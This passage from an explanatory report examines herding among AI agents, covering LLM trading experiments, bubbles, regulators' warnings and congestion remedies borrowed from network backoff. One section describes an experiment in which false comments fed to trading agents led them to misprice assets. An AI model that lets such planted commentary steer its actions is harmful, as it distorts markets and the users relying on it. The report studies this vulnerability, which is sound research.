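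With only language models in the market, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but did worst because it traded the most cautiously. It traded about 1.15 shares per dollar of mispricing, while Gemini traded 1.51.

The result reversed when every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. The average pricing error was then five to seven times as large in a market of only language models as in a market of only random traders. Sonnet's trades moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

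An agent that believed the comments would value an asset worth 120 at only about 92 to 96, so large errors are unsurprising. All the agents read the same comments, and the experiment didn't test giving each agent different ones. Three different models all failed in this way, so mixing them would probably have given little protection. The simulation also varied the share of language models rather than the number of agents, so it didn't test the risk floor.

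### Models that ignore the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that language models herded less than people. They define herding more narrowly than this report has so far, as ignoring one's own information to follow the majority of earlier traders. They tested four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals in London.

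In this experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act one after another, and each sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A market maker sets the price to the asset's expected value, given the trades so far.

In the first version, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal. The price already reflects what earlier traders knew, so each trader should follow their own signal. The models fully followed their signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The models disregarded their signals in about 10% of decisions, while the professionals did so in 31%. When the models traded regardless of the signal, they always went against the majority.

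In the second version, the market maker thinks each trade has only a 14% chance of coming from an informed trader, so the price moves slowly. After two purchases, the price is about 58. A trader who knows that the buyers were probably informed should value the asset at about 69 even after receiving a bad signal, and therefore buy. Herding of this kind would have been optimal in 37% of the models' decisions, but the models never herded.

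The models' explanations show that they resisted the crowd partly because they all made the same mistake. In nearly two-thirds of cases, they calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone, which gives 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one round, two agents were willing to buy at 15.52 despite a bad signal, because they valued the asset at 30. Taking into account what the price revealed about earlier trades would have given a value of about 7.

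Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding was optimal. In the second version, the models herded in 47% of decisions after being told this, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Just telling them to maximise profits, for example as a professional trader, didn't have this effect. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and more capable models might work out for themselves when to herd.

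Changing the signal colours from white and blue exposed another shared weakness. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largely unaffected. A market full of copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have traded in the wrong direction without any agent imitating another.

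### Shared documents and self-fulfilling forecasts

Agents can also become more alike when they retrieve the same documents. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song varied the share of documents that trading agents had in common. The agents saw the same cryptocurrency prices and couldn't communicate. As the overlap rose from none to complete, the average correlation between their actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41, while their average profits did not consistently improve. With 100 agents, that rise in correlation would increase the variance of their combined trades from about 5 times to about 42 times what it would be if they acted independently. Song used historical prices, so the agents' trades did not affect the market.

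Prices did respond to the agents in a study of 15 models by Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earned more when they were accurate. The price depended on their average forecast for the next period:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset's fundamental value, the amount its future dividends justify, is 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, but if everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. A shared forecast in this market pushes the price close to the forecast, whereas at the bar it leads people to act in ways that make it wrong.

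In markets with six copies of one model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Four of these produced them in every run. With another three models, the price stayed at or very near 60. The remaining seven produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made systematically biased forecasts. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment also produced bubbles.

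Saxena and colleagues then combined six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six produced bubbles on their own, yet bubbles formed in about half the runs. In some runs the price stayed close to 60 throughout, while others were calm for 25 periods before a bubble began. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

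Models that had forecast 60 when trading with copies of themselves changed their behaviour when the other traders followed trends. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that tends to form bubbles. Gemini soon began to predict what the others would forecast. It earned about 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously. It earned only 320 points and made the price swings milder.

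Gemini sometimes referred to the price formula even though the prompt did not contain it, so it may have recognised the experiment. These results may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar markets.

In an earlier study, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), copies of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept prices close to an asset's fundamental value, while human groups produced large bubbles. This suggested that language models would calm markets, but one of the study's three markets with six different models also had a bubble.

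### Agents trading real money

In February and March 2026, users of a service called DX Terminal Pro funded 3,505 trading agents with real cryptocurrency. For 21 days, the agents traded memecoins, which are tokens based on jokes or internet trends. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) reports that the agents all ran on the same Qwen model but followed strategies and settings their users had chosen.

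The agents showed signs of herding, yet 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents bought a token and others sold it. The paper concludes that agents can behave differently without using different models. That conclusion is reasonable, but the 92.9% figure is a weak measure of balance, because a period counts even if it has only one sale among many purchases. If a period has 50 trades and each has a 95% chance of being a purchase, there is a 92% chance that the period includes both purchases and sales.

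In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) later gave several leading models 416 situations recorded from live trading. They found no statistically detectable difference in the models' decision quality, but large differences in how stable their choices were. A firm might therefore lose little decision quality by choosing a model whose copies agree less often.

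AI service outages offer indirect evidence from larger markets. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao in which stock-trading volume fell markedly during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news. *AIDA* (2026) found that the creation of trading programs on one cryptocurrency network fell by about a quarter during OpenAI outages, while existing programs kept trading. Many traders evidently depend on the same few services, but this doesn't show that they make the same trades.

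### How the findings fit together

Ross and colleagues provide a useful way to compare these results. They divide an agent's residual into a part that it shares with copies of the same model, a part that it shares with every agent and a part of its own. Let a, c and e be the shares of the variance that come from these three parts, so that a + c + e = 1. Two copies then have a correlation of a + c, while agents running different models have a correlation of c. In a very large population that is evenly divided among k models, the average residual keeps this share of a single agent's variance:

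c + a/k

For example, if a = 0.3 and c = 0.2, a population of copies keeps 50% of the variance. Using five models reduces this to 26%, but no number of models can bring it below 20%.

Shared documents and false commentary increase c, so adding models does little to offset them. The colour mistake is part of a, because one model made it and another did not. Private signals and users' own strategies increase e, which is why agents on a single model can still trade against each other. Hansen and Lee measured whether agents copied earlier traders, but agents can make the same mistake without copying.

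Whether correlation harms a market also depends on what the agents agree about, because a shared estimate of value improves the price if it is accurate and distorts it if it is false. In the forecasting market, the agents' own forecasts created the price they responded to. When the price rose, they all had the same reason to forecast a higher one, so even different models could produce a bubble together.

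### What financial authorities have said

Authorities have mostly issued warnings. As Hansen and Lee report, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in 2024 that widespread AI use could make market participants' models more alike and increase market correlations. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers raised a similar concern about institutions adopting similar models. In the United States, Michael Clements of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, told Fortune in 2025 that herding could result if only a few companies provided the AI.

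In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make the strongest recommendation, which is that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. They argue that monitoring can't remove the risk from a shared model. Their argument is mathematical and uses illustrative numbers instead of market data. Lee co-wrote the herding study, and Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, though they stress that the views are their own and not the Federal Reserve's.

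None of these documents is binding. *Agentic Trading* (2026) lists existing rules that cover some related conduct: bans on market manipulation, requirements to report large positions, and the duty of designated market makers to keep quoting prices. However, a firm can comply with all of these while using the same model as its competitors.

Regulators would also need to know how similarly AI agents at different firms trade. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), suitable measures of herding already exist, but none of the studies it reviewed had applied them to agents in live markets.

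## How identical programs share a channel, and what carries over to AI agents

Since the early 1970s, computer networks have relied on identical programs avoiding collisions with one another. ALOHA, a radio network at the University of Hawaii, connected terminals on different islands to a central computer. All the terminals sent on one shared channel, so overlapping messages destroyed each other. A terminal that received no acknowledgement waited for a random time before resending its message. The wait was random because if two terminals had waited for the same fixed time after a collision, their messages would have collided again on every retry.

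### The chance that exactly one computer sends

Divide time into short slots, and suppose that N computers each have a message to send. The channel can carry one message at a time, so its capacity is 1. If each computer sends with probability p in a given slot, the chance that exactly one sends is

Np(1−p)^(N−1)

since any of the N computers could be the sender and the other N−1 have to stay silent. This is largest at p = 1/N, where it equals

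(1 − 1/N)^(N−1)

For ten computers, that is 0.9⁹, or 0.387. As N grows, it approaches 1/e, about 0.37. As in Hofstadter's telegram puzzle, the chance is zero if all the computers follow the same fixed rule with the same information.

Random sending works well only if p fits the number of senders:

| Computers | Each sends with probability 1/N | Each sends with probability 1/10 | All follow one fixed rule |
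|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| 10 | 38.7% | 38.7% | 0% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 14% | 0% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 0.03% | 0% |

Programs can share a channel efficiently with a success rate of only 37% if failed attempts are much shorter than successful ones. *Ethernet* (Metcalfe and Boggs, 1976) describes a network of 100 computers along a kilometre of cable. The computers listen before sending, so they collide only when several start at almost the same moment. They detect a collision and stop within 16 microseconds, a period called a slot, whereas a long message takes about 1,365 microseconds. When ten computers always have something to send, each slot has a 0.387 chance of success, so they waste an average of (1 − 0.387)/0.387 = 1.58 slots, or 25 microseconds, before one of them gets through. The cable therefore carries messages about 98% of the time if they are long, but 39% of the time if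 they are only as long as a slot. An AI agent that sends a car across town to an occupied charger is in a worse position than the computers in either case, because its failed attempt may take longer than the charging.

### Waiting longer after each collision

A computer on an Ethernet has no count of how many others are waiting to send, so it estimates this from its own collisions. Its average wait starts at one slot for each new message and doubles after each collision. In the standard version, binary exponential backoff, a computer whose message has collided c times waits a random number of slots from 0 to 2^c − 1.

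After two computers collide once, each randomly waits 0 or 1 slots before trying again, so they collide again with probability 1/2. If they do, they choose from four waiting times and collide with probability 1/4, then from eight with probability 1/8. A hundred computers keep colliding for longer, but after seven doublings they are choosing from 128 slots, so they use collisions to adjust their waiting times without knowing how many computers are competing.

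In the two-road models, feedback made the swings worse because everyone responded to a jam by switching to the other road. After a collision on an Ethernet, each computer instead independently picks a random waiting time from a wider range.

In early Ethernet, the end of a message was still a shared signal that caused crowding. Computers that had been waiting to send all started at that moment, and they randomised their timing only after their messages collided.

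Backoff also depends on every computer using it. Suppose nine computers each send with probability 1/10 and a tenth computer always sends. The tenth computer gets through in 0.9⁹ = 38.7% of slots, ten times as often as if it also sent with probability 1/10, and the others never get through. If two computers always send, nothing gets through. Metcalfe and Boggs relied on low-level software in every computer to prevent this.

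### Retries to an overloaded server

Programs usually retry a failed request to a server. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because they take more of the server's time to improve one program's chance of success. If 1,000 requests fail together and every program waits exactly one second, the server receives all 1,000 again at once. Doubling the wait only postpones the next spike. If each program instead retries at a random moment in the next ten seconds, the server receives about 100 requests per second.

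Engineers call this added randomness jitter. Most of Amazon's client libraries now support it, according to a 2023 update to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015). Developers can still undo the benefit with extra retries. If five layers of software each try three times, one request from a user can turn into 3⁵ = 243 database queries. According to tianpan.co's engineering blog post *the thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026), several client libraries for language-model services include jitter, but teams add simple retry loops of their own, which synchronize the requests again.

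For scheduled jobs, Amazon gives each machine a fixed delay, set by the machine's identity rather than by chance. This makes it easier for engineers to recognise a recurring overload.

### Overloads in 2025 and 2026

Two large outages in 2025 show what happens without random delays. In June, Google's systems restarted after a fault and together overloaded the infrastructure they depended on. Google said that the software lacked randomised backoff, and the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. In September, a bug made the dashboards of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, send far too many requests to one of its services. When engineers restarted the service, all the dashboards logged in again at once and destabilised it. Cloudflare promised to add random delays and more capacity (Cloudflare,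 2025).

Those clients were ordinary programs, but overloads involving AI agents have occurred at GitHub, where developers store and share code. On 9 February 2026, a surge in traffic exceeded an internal limit on requests to GitHub's coding agent. About 154,000 users saw failed requests over roughly six hours, according to GitHub's *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026). GitHub (2026) also reported nine incidents of degraded service in May. It attributed its rapid traffic growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic work, but did not attribute the incidents to that work. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that the company began preparing for ten times its capacity in October 2025 and had raised the target to 30 times by February.

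This is evidence of growing demand, but not of herding. A service can run out of capacity because it has more users, even if they act independently. Counts of requests per second would help distinguish herding from growing demand. If independent users send an average of 10,000 requests per second, the count typically varies by only about 100. Much larger swings would suggest that something is synchronising the users.

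### A random draw made outside the model

Backoff works because ordinary code draws the random numbers. Language models randomise poorly by themselves, so a deployer can use the model to judge whether a place is worth having and a program to decide at random whether to request one. The program needs either a suitable request probability, which depends on the capacity and the number of agents, or feedback it can use to adjust that probability.

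The drawback is unused capacity. At the bar, if each agent goes with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, overloads fall from about 46% of rounds to about 2%, but ten of the 60 places are empty on average. The draw also doesn't account for urgency unless the program is written to include it.

Lowering the probability that each user goes makes it more attractive to ignore the random draw and always go. When everyone else goes half the time, a user who does this finds room about 98% of the time. A company that runs all the agents can prevent this, but competing companies would each need a way to check that the others' agents follow the draw.

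### Assigned turns and reservations

Agents can fill every place by taking turns, as the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem illustrates. The problem is named after cheap eateries that were once common in Kolkata. Every day, N customers each choose one of N restaurants. Each restaurant serves only one of the customers who turn up, and the rest go without food.

If everyone chooses at random, a given restaurant stays empty with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, so about 63% of customers eat. If everyone follows the same fixed rule, they all go to one restaurant and only one person eats. Feedback also helps here. Suppose each customer returns to yesterday's restaurant with a probability of one divided by the number of customers who went there yesterday, and otherwise picks another at random. A customer who was alone always returns, while crowds tend to break up, and about 79% of customers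 eat.

With a rota, everybody eats from the first day. Each customer starts at a different restaurant and moves to the next one every day. This requires a list that gives each customer a different number, and everyone has to accept the same order. If the restaurants are equally good, nobody gains by defecting, because a customer who goes to someone else's restaurant has only a 50% chance of eating. Defecting is worthwhile only if that restaurant is more than twice as good as the assigned one.

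Fixed turns waste capacity when demand is irregular. If each agent needs a place on only one day in ten, nine-tenths of the turns go unused. Metcalfe and Boggs rejected fixed time slots because computers send messages in bursts. Reservations avoid this waste by giving places only to agents that request them. But every agent then depends on the booking system, and agents can book places they may not need.

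### A public signal and distinct names

A public coin toss sends identical agents to the same place, but it can separate agents with different names. For example, the bar could number its 100 customers from 0 to 99 and publish a random number in the same range each week. Each customer adds the published number to their own, subtracts 100 if the total is 100 or more, and goes if the result is below 60. Exactly 60 people go every week, and over time everyone goes equally often. Those who stay home know that the bar is full, so they have no reason to break the rule.

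This needs an up-to-date register that covers every company's agents. An owner could cheat by registering one agent under several names, so the register also needs identity checks.

Instead of consecutive numbers, agents can use a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. Each agent hashes its name together with the week's public number and goes if the result falls in the lowest 60% of the range. Attendance varies as much as it would with independent draws, but anyone can check afterwards whether an agent followed the rule, which they couldn't do if the draws were private.

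### Prices

Prices work best when agents can ask for different amounts. In the server experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents shared 20 teraflops, and excessive requests reduced what everyone received. If the other four agents each ask for 4, an agent that asks for x > 4 receives

x × (20/(16+x))²

An agent gets a full teraflop for each one it requests, up to 4. Just above 4, it gets only 0.6 teraflops for each extra one requested, and less after that. Suppose the server charges 0.8 of the value of a teraflop for each teraflop requested. An agent then gains by requesting up to 4 and loses by requesting more, so requests of 4 each are an equilibrium.

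Agents pay most of what the computing power is worth, although the operator could return the money in equal shares. They have to weigh money against service, and those with large budgets may still take more than others. If identical agents value a single place equally, a price can't separate them either, and an auction would end in a tie that needs a random draw. A published price is also a shared signal, so if every copy waits for it to fall below the same level, they all arrive together.

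### Different models

Using several models breaks one large crowd into smaller ones. Suppose 100 copies of a model always agree, and they go to the bar in 60% of weeks. The standard deviation of attendance is 49. With five independent models of 20 copies each, it falls to 22. That is still more than four times the 4.9 that 100 independent draws would give.

As in trading, similarities between the models would limit the benefit. Some users would also have to accept a weaker or more expensive model. They could switch to the best one instead, and the variety would disappear as more users did.

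### Controlling who sees what

An operator can also limit what agents learn about each other. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, play 20 rounds of a bar game. An agent that went to the bar scored 10 if at most six agents went and −2 if more did, while an agent that stayed home scored 1. Every agent saw its own history and the previous attendance. The researchers varied the number of links between agents from 0 to 90. Each link let one agent see another's past choices.

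The group's total score, which gives later rounds slightly less weight, was 192 with no links. A few links raised it, but it fell to 125 with all 90, when the agents could see everyone's choices. That is about the same as the 128 they would have scored if everyone had stayed home throughout. The agents coordinated badly even without links, since they would have scored about 510 by tossing independent coins and 821 with six visitors in every round.

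With 40 links, who saw whom also mattered. The worst arrangement was a "barbell", two tightly linked groups joined by only a narrow connection. Ilami and Heydari think bad habits became entrenched inside each group. They describe observation mainly as a channel for imitation, but in the bar game the agents tended to do the opposite of what they saw. Agents that see the same choices can still crowd together by all avoiding those choices.

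The study used one model and one crowding game. The prompt told agents that going was usually the better choice, and the researchers chose this prompt because it made attendance swing. The numbers may therefore not carry over to other agents. In the traffic experiments, warning only some drivers also reduced crowding, but the best share of drivers to warn depended on the model.

Withholding information can hurt performance. The same agents did better with more links in two games where they benefited from agreement or from sharing discoveries. Withholding information is also hard to enforce, because an agent that obtains the missing records elsewhere may gain an advantage, which would encourage others to do the same.

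### Testing a population before deployment

A developer can estimate how strongly copies will correlate without running them together. Copies with the same prompt draw their replies independently, so their choices are correlated only because they face the same situations. Let p be the probability that the model chooses "go" in a given situation, and p̄ its average over all situations. The correlation between two copies is then

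ρ = Var(p) / [p̄(1−p̄)]

Suppose the model goes 90% of the time after a quiet week and 30% after a crowded one, and the two kinds of week are equally common. Then p̄ is 0.6, the variance of p is 0.09 and ρ is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. Asking the model the same question many times in each situation is enough to estimate the 90% and 30% probabilities.

This leaves out feedback, in which the copies' choices determine which situations come next. A fuller test would vary the number of copies while keeping the capacity and the total number of agents fixed. For example, a test with 100 agents and 60 places could use 1, 10, 30, 60 and then 100 copies, with people or models already in use making up the rest.

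For each mix, the developer should report average attendance, the correlation between copies, and how often and how badly they overload the resource. The developer should also report payoffs separately for the copies' users and for everyone else, since a group's average can hide who is worse off, as it did in the mixed traffic groups. Some runs should restart all the copies at once, since that is how the trouble spread at Google and Cloudflare. The developer would need to test again after changing the model or prompt.

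The number of copies also determines how weak a correlation the test can detect. Over 200 independent rounds, chance typically changes the measured variance by about 10%. With ten copies, a correlation of 0.01 raises the variance by only 9%, so the test would probably miss it. A test with 100 copies would detect it easily.

### Regulation outside finance

Financial authorities have warned about correlated trading, and Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, extend the concern to data protection and online content. Agents at many firms might make the same mistake about when to collect or share personal data. Content-monitoring systems might share the same wrong view of which posts deserve protection as free speech. Correlated behaviour among people can also be unintentional. The hedge funds of August 2007 hurt one another without having agreed to trade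 alike, so Reed and colleagues overstate the contrast with AI when they describe correlated human behaviour as always intentional.

Reed and colleagues propose that regulation should cover the companies that develop and adapt models and the firms that use them. These companies would have to share more information about risks. Regulators would monitor whole systems while they operate, probably with AI tools, and might have the power to suspend an agent. Monitoring across firms makes sense for this problem, because a firm that sees only its own agents can't tell whether others are making the same choice. But Reed and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may lack the expertise, and that a supplier could face conflicting rules from different countries.

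Not all the remedies for congestion carry over to these areas. If every platform wrongly removes the same kind of post, no resource runs out, and removing half of those posts at random would only make the decisions arbitrary. Using different models on different platforms might help more, since an author could still publish a post on one platform after another wrongly removed it.
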